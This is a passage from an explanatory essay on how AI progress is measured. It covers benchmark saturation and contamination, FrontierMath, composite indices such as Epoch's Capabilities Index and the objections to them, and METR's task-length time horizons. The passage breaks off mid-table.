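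Developers also choose how to run a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons why its results for some earlier OpenAI models differed from the company's own: OpenAI may have given the models better supporting software or more computing time, or used a different subset of the problems. Outsiders often can't check such details. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis that found only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results.

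### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both cases the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably, but on a saturated benchmark those scores are also close to the ceiling. On a stagnated benchmark, better models may spread the scores out again.

To measure this, they took 60 text benchmarks and compared the best score on each, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

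$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

Here *SE* is the expected random error in the gap between the two scores. If the gap is small compared with this error, the saturation index *S* is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues rated saturation as high when *S* was at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

The finding that nearly half have saturated depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the error. They treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 92%. *S* is a high 0.86 if the test is treated as having 20 questions, but only 0.05 if all 400 are counted. When the researchers switched to full test sizes, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five. The ranking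 is therefore much more secure than the share counted as saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It would rate a test as highly saturated if the top five models all scored about 30%.

About 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers left out benchmarks without up-to-date results and so probably missed tests that saturated early and fell out of use.

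Many benchmark designers keep their test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. But only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private (eight in another version of the paper), which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which could explain part of the difference. ARC-AGI, one of the paper's examples of a durable benchmark, has since held up less well. In OpenAI's September 2026 tables, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version.

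### Retirement and re-testing

Once a benchmark saturates, developers tend to stop reporting it. Histories of technology keep the steam engine and omit some old inventions because people have forgotten them, but developers drop tasks from benchmark suites because models have mastered them. The average score on such a suite can therefore stay the same for years while models improve.

Researchers can repeat a benchmark measurement by giving a new test to an old model, whereas nobody can invent the steam engine again to find out how hard it was. In the renewal example, the best model at the end of a cycle scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. In log-odds these scores are 1 and −1, so the new test is two units harder. Adding up such steps over four years gives a total gain of four units at the original pace and eight at double speed, which the separate scores don't show.

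This calculation assumes that both tests have equally steep curves. Checking this requires scores from at least two models on both tests, because the gap between the models' scores will be smaller on the test with the shallower curve. Item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together, relies on the same kind of overlap between tests.

Testing new models on old benchmarks is riskier than the reverse because a recent model may have seen an old test during training, a problem known as contamination. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of those posted later. An old model can't have trained on questions written after its release, but it may score zero on a much harder test. Researchers then need models of intermediate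 ability to link the old results to the new.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To address possible contamination, OpenAI made a second version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Familiarity with the older flaws could explain part of the drops, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra's lead over Sol on the new version is better evidence of progress than either model's score on the old one.

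### Which models get tested

Published research can also give an outdated picture of AI because of the models it tests. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large research database and found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models on applied tasks in fields including medicine, law and programming. They used Epoch AI's composite index of model ability to compare the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing.

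In the median paper, the strongest model was 10.45 points behind the frontier. By comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. In the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, the papers most often relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

The size of the lag is uncertain because only 18% of the papers available in full stated when testing took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points with no assumed delay and falls to 3.83 with a delay of one year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52. The lag appears under every assumption, but the largest estimate is about four times the smallest.

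The gap also widened by about four points a year, so a trend based on these papers would rise more slowly than the frontier. The effect resembles recognition lag, but grows over time. Readers may not notice, because an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than those with positive ones, and found no clear difference.

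### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how these choices affect a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Tiers 1–3 contain 295 problems and Tier 4 contains 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

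A model answers by submitting a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object, which a computer can check. The benchmark therefore leaves out problems that ask for a proof, although proofs are a large part of what mathematicians produce.

A percentage point on FrontierMath doesn't represent a fixed amount of mathematical skill, because the score depends on which problems the designers included. Suppose 30 of the 295 lower-tier problems all require one technique. If a model learns that technique, its score rises by about ten points. If only three problems required it, the same improvement in skill would raise the score by about one point. Someone who saw only the scores would think the model had improved far more in the first case.

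Sorting problems by how hard people find them doesn't give us a consistent unit for measuring progress either. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4. The gap is small even though the lower tiers have problems suitable for students and Tier 4 has problems that can occupy a researcher for days.

OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it, which raises the possibility of contamination. When GPT-5.4 Pro was tested, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Tier 4 result is the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped.

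Tier 4 has nevertheless gone from almost unsolved to saturated in little more than a year. When it launched in July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. The table adds two later results from Epoch AI and the score OpenAI announced in September 2026.

| Model or date | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, July 2025 | Original | About 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | −1.9 |
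| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The early scores are based on very few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 problems. The model solved only four problems in both runs, so chance clearly affected which ones it solved.

The test also changed during the last step in the table. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, including the public ones, and removed 7. Across all four tiers, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, and that Epoch AI re-tested a selection of notable models on the new version.

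In the most extreme case, all 19 faulty problems would have been impossible to get right, so even a flawless model could have scored only about 62% on the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro would then have solved about 60% of the sound problems instead of 38%, and the best model of July 2025 about 8% instead of 5%. The last step would shrink from 60 points to about 38, while the total rise would still be about 90 points. There is strong evidence that models improved hugely on these problems, but the table can't show whether progress sped up towards the end.

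GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4. A better model could solve only one more, so the test can no longer measure progress at the frontier. Epoch AI has also built FrontierMath: Open Problems, the collection of unsolved problems that Burnham described. Each solution is a new result that some mathematician wanted, but the designers still had to choose problems whose solutions a program can check.

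## Combining benchmarks into one number

Single benchmarks such as FrontierMath saturate so quickly that measuring progress over a long period requires combining many of them. This requires deciding how much weight to give a point on each benchmark and how to compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The usual methods are to average the scores, to treat each benchmark's ranking of the models as a vote, or to estimate a hidden ability that would explain the scores. Adding or dropping a benchmark affects these methods very differently.

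### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version in use since November 2026 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
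| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A weighted average is easy to check. A model that gains 10 percentage points on FrontierCode gains 1.5 points on the index, while the same gain on AutomationBench adds 0.5. But the weights depend on a judgement about what matters, and someone who cared mainly about science could reasonably give it 40% instead of 25%.

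The stated weights also don't fully determine how much each test counts. AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects, has no percentage score. Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. It then turns each rating into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 0.75 points on the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points, even though the official weight would still be 15%.

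Changing the tests can sharply change an average. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, added three harder ones and changed the weights. The table compares scores that Aigazine reported for the old version with those that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported for the new one.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
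| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |

Gemini 3 Pro went from leading Claude Opus 4.5 by three points to trailing it by one, although neither model had changed. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had dropped, replaced or revised all ten tests in the January version. Some revisions matter little; after upgrading its grading models and one test in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings. Even so, the scores it published at different dates don't form a single series.

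A test also has more influence on an average if models' scores on it are widely spread. For example, if someone spoiled half the answer key of Test 1, no model could get those questions right.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original tests | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Model B, original tests | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Model A, spoiled answer key | 45% | 40% | 42.5% |
| Model B, spoiled answer key | 35% | 55% | 45% |

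Model A still wins Test 1 and Model B still wins Test 2, but the overall winner has changed. Faulty questions in a test shrink the gaps between models' scores, which reduces that test's influence on the overall ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) showed that adding random errors to answer keys could substantially reorder the top models on a real leaderboard. Real benchmarks do contain such errors, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed.

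### Ranks and votes

Ranking the models on each test avoids this problem, because shrinking the gaps doesn't change the order. Zhang and Hardt compare this to an election in which benchmarks are the voters and models are the candidates. But elections can produce a cycle, as these three benchmarks do.

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Coding | B | C | A |
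| Science | C | A | B |

Model A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever model we rank first, another one beats it on most of the benchmarks.

The Borda count is one way to get a result. Here it gives a model two points for each first place and one for each second place, so all three models tie with three points. Dropping any one benchmark breaks the tie, but the winner depends on which benchmark is dropped.

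| Benchmark dropped | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Coding | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Science | 2 | 3 | 1 |

More elaborate voting rules don't remove the difficulty. *Metritocracy* (2025) lists several that researchers have proposed for benchmarks, including the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters about the fewest pairs. In this example, three rankings tie under that rule.

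In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has a weakness. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns methods that turn a set of rankings into one overall ranking. We would like such a method to meet three conditions:

- No single benchmark always decides the result.
- If every benchmark places model X above model Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the benchmarks order those two models, and not on any other model.

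With three or more models, no method can meet all three conditions for every possible set of rankings. Any method that meets the first two will sometimes let an extra model change the order of two others. But many sets of rankings don't cause this problem, so the theorem doesn't make every combined ranking arbitrary.

HELM, a large suite of language tests, ranks models by win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, models 1 and 2 tie for first place among three models, with ten wins each over nine tasks. Adding a fourth model doesn't change the order of the first three on any task, but model 2 beats the new model on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. A company could therefore change the order of its rivals' models by releasing a weak model.

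Zhang and Hardt then measured this instability in seven suites that average scores and eleven that use rankings. They also measured each suite's diversity, meaning how much model rankings differ across its tasks. More diverse suites were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. None did better than a straight-line trade-off between diversity and stability, running from a suite that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable, to one whose tasks rank models at random.

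Part of this result follows from logic, since reweighting the tasks cannot change the overall order if they all rank the models identically. Zhang and Hardt also looked for the largest reordering they could cause, so their figures describe the worst case, not the usual effect of editing a test. But their work does show that stability alone is poor evidence of a good index, because a suite may be stable when its tests all measure the same thing.

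*Beyond Arrow* (2026) points out exceptions to Arrow's result, in which consistent rankings are possible because the benchmarks' rankings follow certain patterns. For example, suppose models lie on a line from strongest at mathematics to strongest at coding, and each benchmark ranks them by how close they are to its own point on the line. An odd number of such benchmarks can't produce a majority cycle. Real benchmarks are probably not this orderly. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini find that model rankings differ substantially even between subjects within MMLU.

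Even a perfect voting rule would give only an ordinal scale, so measuring pace requires an estimate of the distances between models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to estimate those distances. Epoch AI publishes it and keeps it up to date, using the method that Ho and colleagues set out in 2025. The method is close to item response theory, but it uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. It assumes that

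$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\left(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The slope *α* is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply the score rises with capability. The function *σ* is the logistic curve from the earlier example of renewed tests, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart.

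Only the scores are known at the start. The computer begins with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.

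The method handles the gaps by linking old and new tests through models that took both, much as re-testing does. In this simplified example, both slopes are 1 and the old test's difficulty is 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
| 2024 model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| 2026 model | Not tested | 88% | 5 |

The 2024 model has a capability of 2, which is one unit below the new test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. The 2026 model is two units above that difficulty, so its capability is 5. The 2026 model is therefore six units ahead of the 2022 model, although the two have no test in common.

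The result depends on the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 2.5 and the 2026 model at 3.5, so the total gain would shrink from 6 units to 4.5. Researchers can estimate a test's slope only if several models with known capabilities have scored between its floor and ceiling.

Epoch AI includes a model only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar scale, instead requires each benchmark to have at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after. Every benchmark therefore directly links older and newer results, but the rule excludes tests used only before or only after that date.

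Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Every predicted score stays the same if you add the same number to all capabilities and difficulties, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, these conventions don't affect the size of one gain relative to another.

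On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

### What happens when the benchmarks change

Adding a hard test affects an index like the ECI much less than it affects an average. If a model averages 80% on three tests and scores 10% on a fourth, its average falls to 62.5%. But if other models also do badly on the new test, the ECI treats that test as difficult, and the model's capability score may barely change.

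Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. The method also fits all the results at once, so new results can slightly shift the estimate for a model that nobody has retested.

To see how much the measured pace depended on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, within about a fifth of the original.

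This is good evidence that no single benchmark produces the trend. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks represent AI ability in general, because a random selection from a biased collection has roughly the same bias. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Benchmarks that nobody has built, such as the missing medical tests described in the previous section, can't appear in any of the 100 selections.

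The choice of period affected the estimated pace more than most of the random selections did. Ho and colleagues' main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. When they added about 100 older scores, the estimate fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower in the earlier years, or the few early scores may be unreliable.

The researchers also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular tests. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, of which nine were optimized-for and ten were not. The models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is about a fifth of a year's progress, although the paper puts it at a sixth.

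The gap could easily be due to chance. When Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random, they got a gap at least as large about 22% of the time. But with only 19 benchmarks, this test could miss a real effect. Publishing a score is also a rough sign of tuning, since a developer could train for a benchmark without reporting the result.

The gap inflates the measured pace of progress only if it has grown. If tuning had always inflated capabilities by 0.12 units, the inflation would cancel out when we subtract one year's capability from the next. If the inflation had grown from nothing to 0.12 units over two years, it would account for 0.06 of the 0.55 units gained each year, or about 11%. Ho and colleagues measured the average gap but not its trend, so we can't tell from their result which case is true.

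The index's use of best scores could matter more than tuning. Gringras and Salahshoor note that it takes each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model may think. Trying more settings raises the best score even if the differences between them are pure chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points above a typical run. Newer models will look slightly too good if testers try more settings on them.

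The index also doesn't correct for near-duplicate benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would have about twice the influence. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using results on individual questions, but those aren't available for many benchmarks.

### Whether one ability is enough

A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this by calculating rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

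These correlations partly reflect the passage of time, as Epoch AI points out. Suppose two models come out each year for three years, and each year's pair beats all earlier models on two tests, but the tests always rank the pair in opposite orders. The rank correlation between the tests across all six models is still 0.83, because both rank newer models above older ones. Benchmarks may therefore correlate strongly over several years of progress but give little help in choosing between two current models.

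The individual benchmarks also have a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI. Some correlation is expected, because Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

There is evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than one ability. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham, who found that two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The main one was close to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often combine strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

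The index's errors show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

When benchmarks measure more than one ability, changing the mix of benchmarks can distort the measured pace. Suppose models gain 1 unit a year in coding and 0.2 in vision. An index that weights the two equally rises by 0.6 units a year. If designers then add enough coding tests to make coding 80% of the index, the index rises by 0.84 units a year. The measured pace increases by 40%, although models are improving at the same rate as before. Lewis suggests this as one possible explanation for an apparent speed-up in the ECI in 2024.

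Epoch AI has responded in part by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It gives the example of a model that could score 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall because it does worse in other subjects. Separate indices avoid mixing abilities, but they don't determine how much each ability should count towards progress in AI as a whole.

The case for several abilities is even stronger when human scores are included. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the opposite. No single scale of ability and difficulty can produce both patterns.

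A 2026 extension of the ECI scores each model or group of people on four abilities. Its developers named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering, which covers older and mostly saturated tests. Using four abilities predicted withheld benchmark scores better than using one. These estimates put models ahead of even committees of experts on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but still behind experts on fluid intelligence.

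The extra detail was hard to estimate reliably because scores existed for only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities, so the developers added two. They required human groups with more expertise to be at least as good at everything as comparable groups with less. They also assumed that each release in a family of models tends to improve on the last, and by more if the gap between releases is longer. The second assumption is a problem for measuring pace because, where scores are scarce, it produces part of the estimated progress. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

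### The objection to the curve

Lewis accepts that the ECI puts models in a reasonable order but denies that it measures the distances between them. Those distances come from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and conventional. A different curve would give different gains for the same scores. The table compares the logistic curve with a straight line for one benchmark, counting the rise from 27% to 50% as one unit.

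| Rise in score | Gain with the logistic curve | Gain with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The two versions roughly agree in the middle of the range, but near the ceiling the same improvement counts for more than four times as much under the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. We therefore can't tell from the existing scores which column is right.

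Using many benchmarks reduces the disagreement, since a model that scores near the maximum on one test will usually score near the middle on another. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the broad picture. When Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank, the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original scores, and charts of the two looked much alike.

That finding suggests that the long upward trend doesn't depend much on the curve. It can't show that the distances are right, because two series can have a correlation of 0.97 and still differ a lot in pace. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, but the numbers rise by 1 each time, while the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19.

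Lewis is more concerned that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. The method allows benchmarks to differ in difficulty and slope, but on every one it treats a rise from 88% to 95% as about as much progress as a rise from 27% to 50%. That may be true of a test whose questions vary smoothly in difficulty, but it would be false of one with a few extremely hard questions at the end. Lewis argues that without the assumption of a common shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

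Finding benchmarks with equal slopes would solve part of the problem, because one unit of capability would then always mean the same change in the log-odds of a right answer. But the unit would still measure success at answering benchmark questions, and Lewis sees no reason why equal gains in that success should be equal gains in mathematical or programming ability.

Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a gain of 10 points is equally "impressive" whether a model starts at 100 or at 140. It says that other things we care about needn't rise in proportion to the index, but that a steeper trend does mean faster progress.

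The method uses no information about dates, yet it shows the capabilities of the best models rising in a fairly straight line over time. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because relabelling the capability axis can straighten any steadily rising curve.

The claim about impressiveness is easier to check, and the early evidence is against it. In Ho and colleagues' longer series, capability rose by 0.61 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 0.99 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many people found the first advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later advance less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Lewis thinks the distances merely reflect the method's assumptions.

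Epoch AI's practical case for the ECI is more convincing. The index covers a longer period than any single benchmark could, and it costs little because it mostly reuses existing results. Epoch AI also runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which limits the harm if developers publish only their best scores. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the combined number is harder to interpret. The index is good evidence that models have improved greatly and a useful guide to which are ahead, but it is much less reliable for detecting modest changes in pace.

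### Predicting scores on other tasks

The checks so far mostly compare an index with the benchmarks that produced it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, which was whether a model's answers to a few questions could predict its scores on tasks it had not yet attempted.

They first collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding and business. The experiment then had four steps:

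1. They used the answers of 55 models to estimate the difficulty of each question and the abilities it required.
2. They gave each of the other ten models a small number of questions, choosing each one to reveal as much as possible given the answers so far.
3. From those answers, they estimated the model's abilities and predicted its scores on 112 tasks from which it had seen no questions.
4. They compared the predictions with the model's actual scores.

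Across 20 random divisions of the models, the predictions were wrong by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 questions. After 128 questions, the average error was below 6 points.

The version with several abilities predicted better than the version with one, which agrees with the evidence for a second dimension. The advantage was small when there was little data. When the researchers chose all the questions in advance, the two versions did about equally well with up to 32 questions. With about a thousand questions, a simple regression fitted separately to each task predicted better than either version.

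These results support the idea behind composite indices, because 16 answers could reveal almost nothing about 112 other tasks if each task needed an unrelated skill. But an error of 7 points is larger than many differences between leading models, such as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor on GPQA Diamond.

The experiment was also easier than predicting the future of AI. The 112 tasks were new to the ten models but not to the other 55, so the researchers already knew how hard the tasks were. They divided the models at random rather than by date, so they could use newer models to help predict the scores of older ones. Their main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now dominate the frontier. A preliminary analysis suggested the method works for those too.

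Accurate predictions can't resolve Lewis's objection, because they would be just as accurate if we relabelled the scale. Relabelling can turn steady progress into a speed-up, as squaring the scores did in an earlier example, but researchers could undo it before predicting any score. To give the units a definite meaning, researchers have to connect ability to something other than test scores, such as how long a task takes a person.

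## Measuring AI by the length of tasks

In March 2025, METR proposed measuring AI ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Drexler's speeds, bandwidths and prices had no common unit, but almost any task can be measured by how long it takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different kinds of task. With this unit, METR doesn't have to decide how many points a task is worth, but it still has to decide which tasks to include and whom to time.

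The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model spends on it. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all.

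| Set | Tasks | Time a person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1–30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute–30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a model-training script run faster |

METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the HCAST tasks, with bonuses for finishing quickly. These professionals had about five years' experience on average. METR's own staff did the very short SWAA tasks, using software that timed them precisely. The three task sets together had more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

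A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour long, rather than the 75 minutes an ordinary average would give. Every RE-Bench task, however, counts as eight hours long, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

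$$p=\sigma\left(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\right)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The function *σ* is the same logistic curve as in the ECI. The method resembles item response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take instead of by the models' results.

Suppose a model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. In log-odds, these are 1.21 and −0.62, a fall of 1.83 over three doublings of task length, or 0.61 per doubling. A 50% chance of success has log-odds of zero, which the model reaches about two doublings above 15 minutes, so its 50% horizon is about one hour. An 80% chance has log-odds of 1.39, which puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. The real calculation uses every task at once and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble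 others.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

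Doing better on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, and its estimated 50% horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### How far the horizon has moved

In the original results, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon.

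METR (2026) revised the suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others.

| | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 (95% interval) | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

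Measured progress across the same models is noticeably faster on the revised suite than on the original. On the original suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or 4.7 doublings. On the revised suite, it grew from 3.5 minutes to 214, or 5.9 doublings. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it added them without strict selection rules. The suite's tasks were not drawn from a declared population, known as a sampling frame, so there is no independent way to decide which mix is right.

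Horizon estimates for 2026 models are very uncertain because the suite contains few tasks long enough for these models to fail. The table combines METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 with later figures for Opus 4.6, from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and for Claude Mythos Preview, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
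|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
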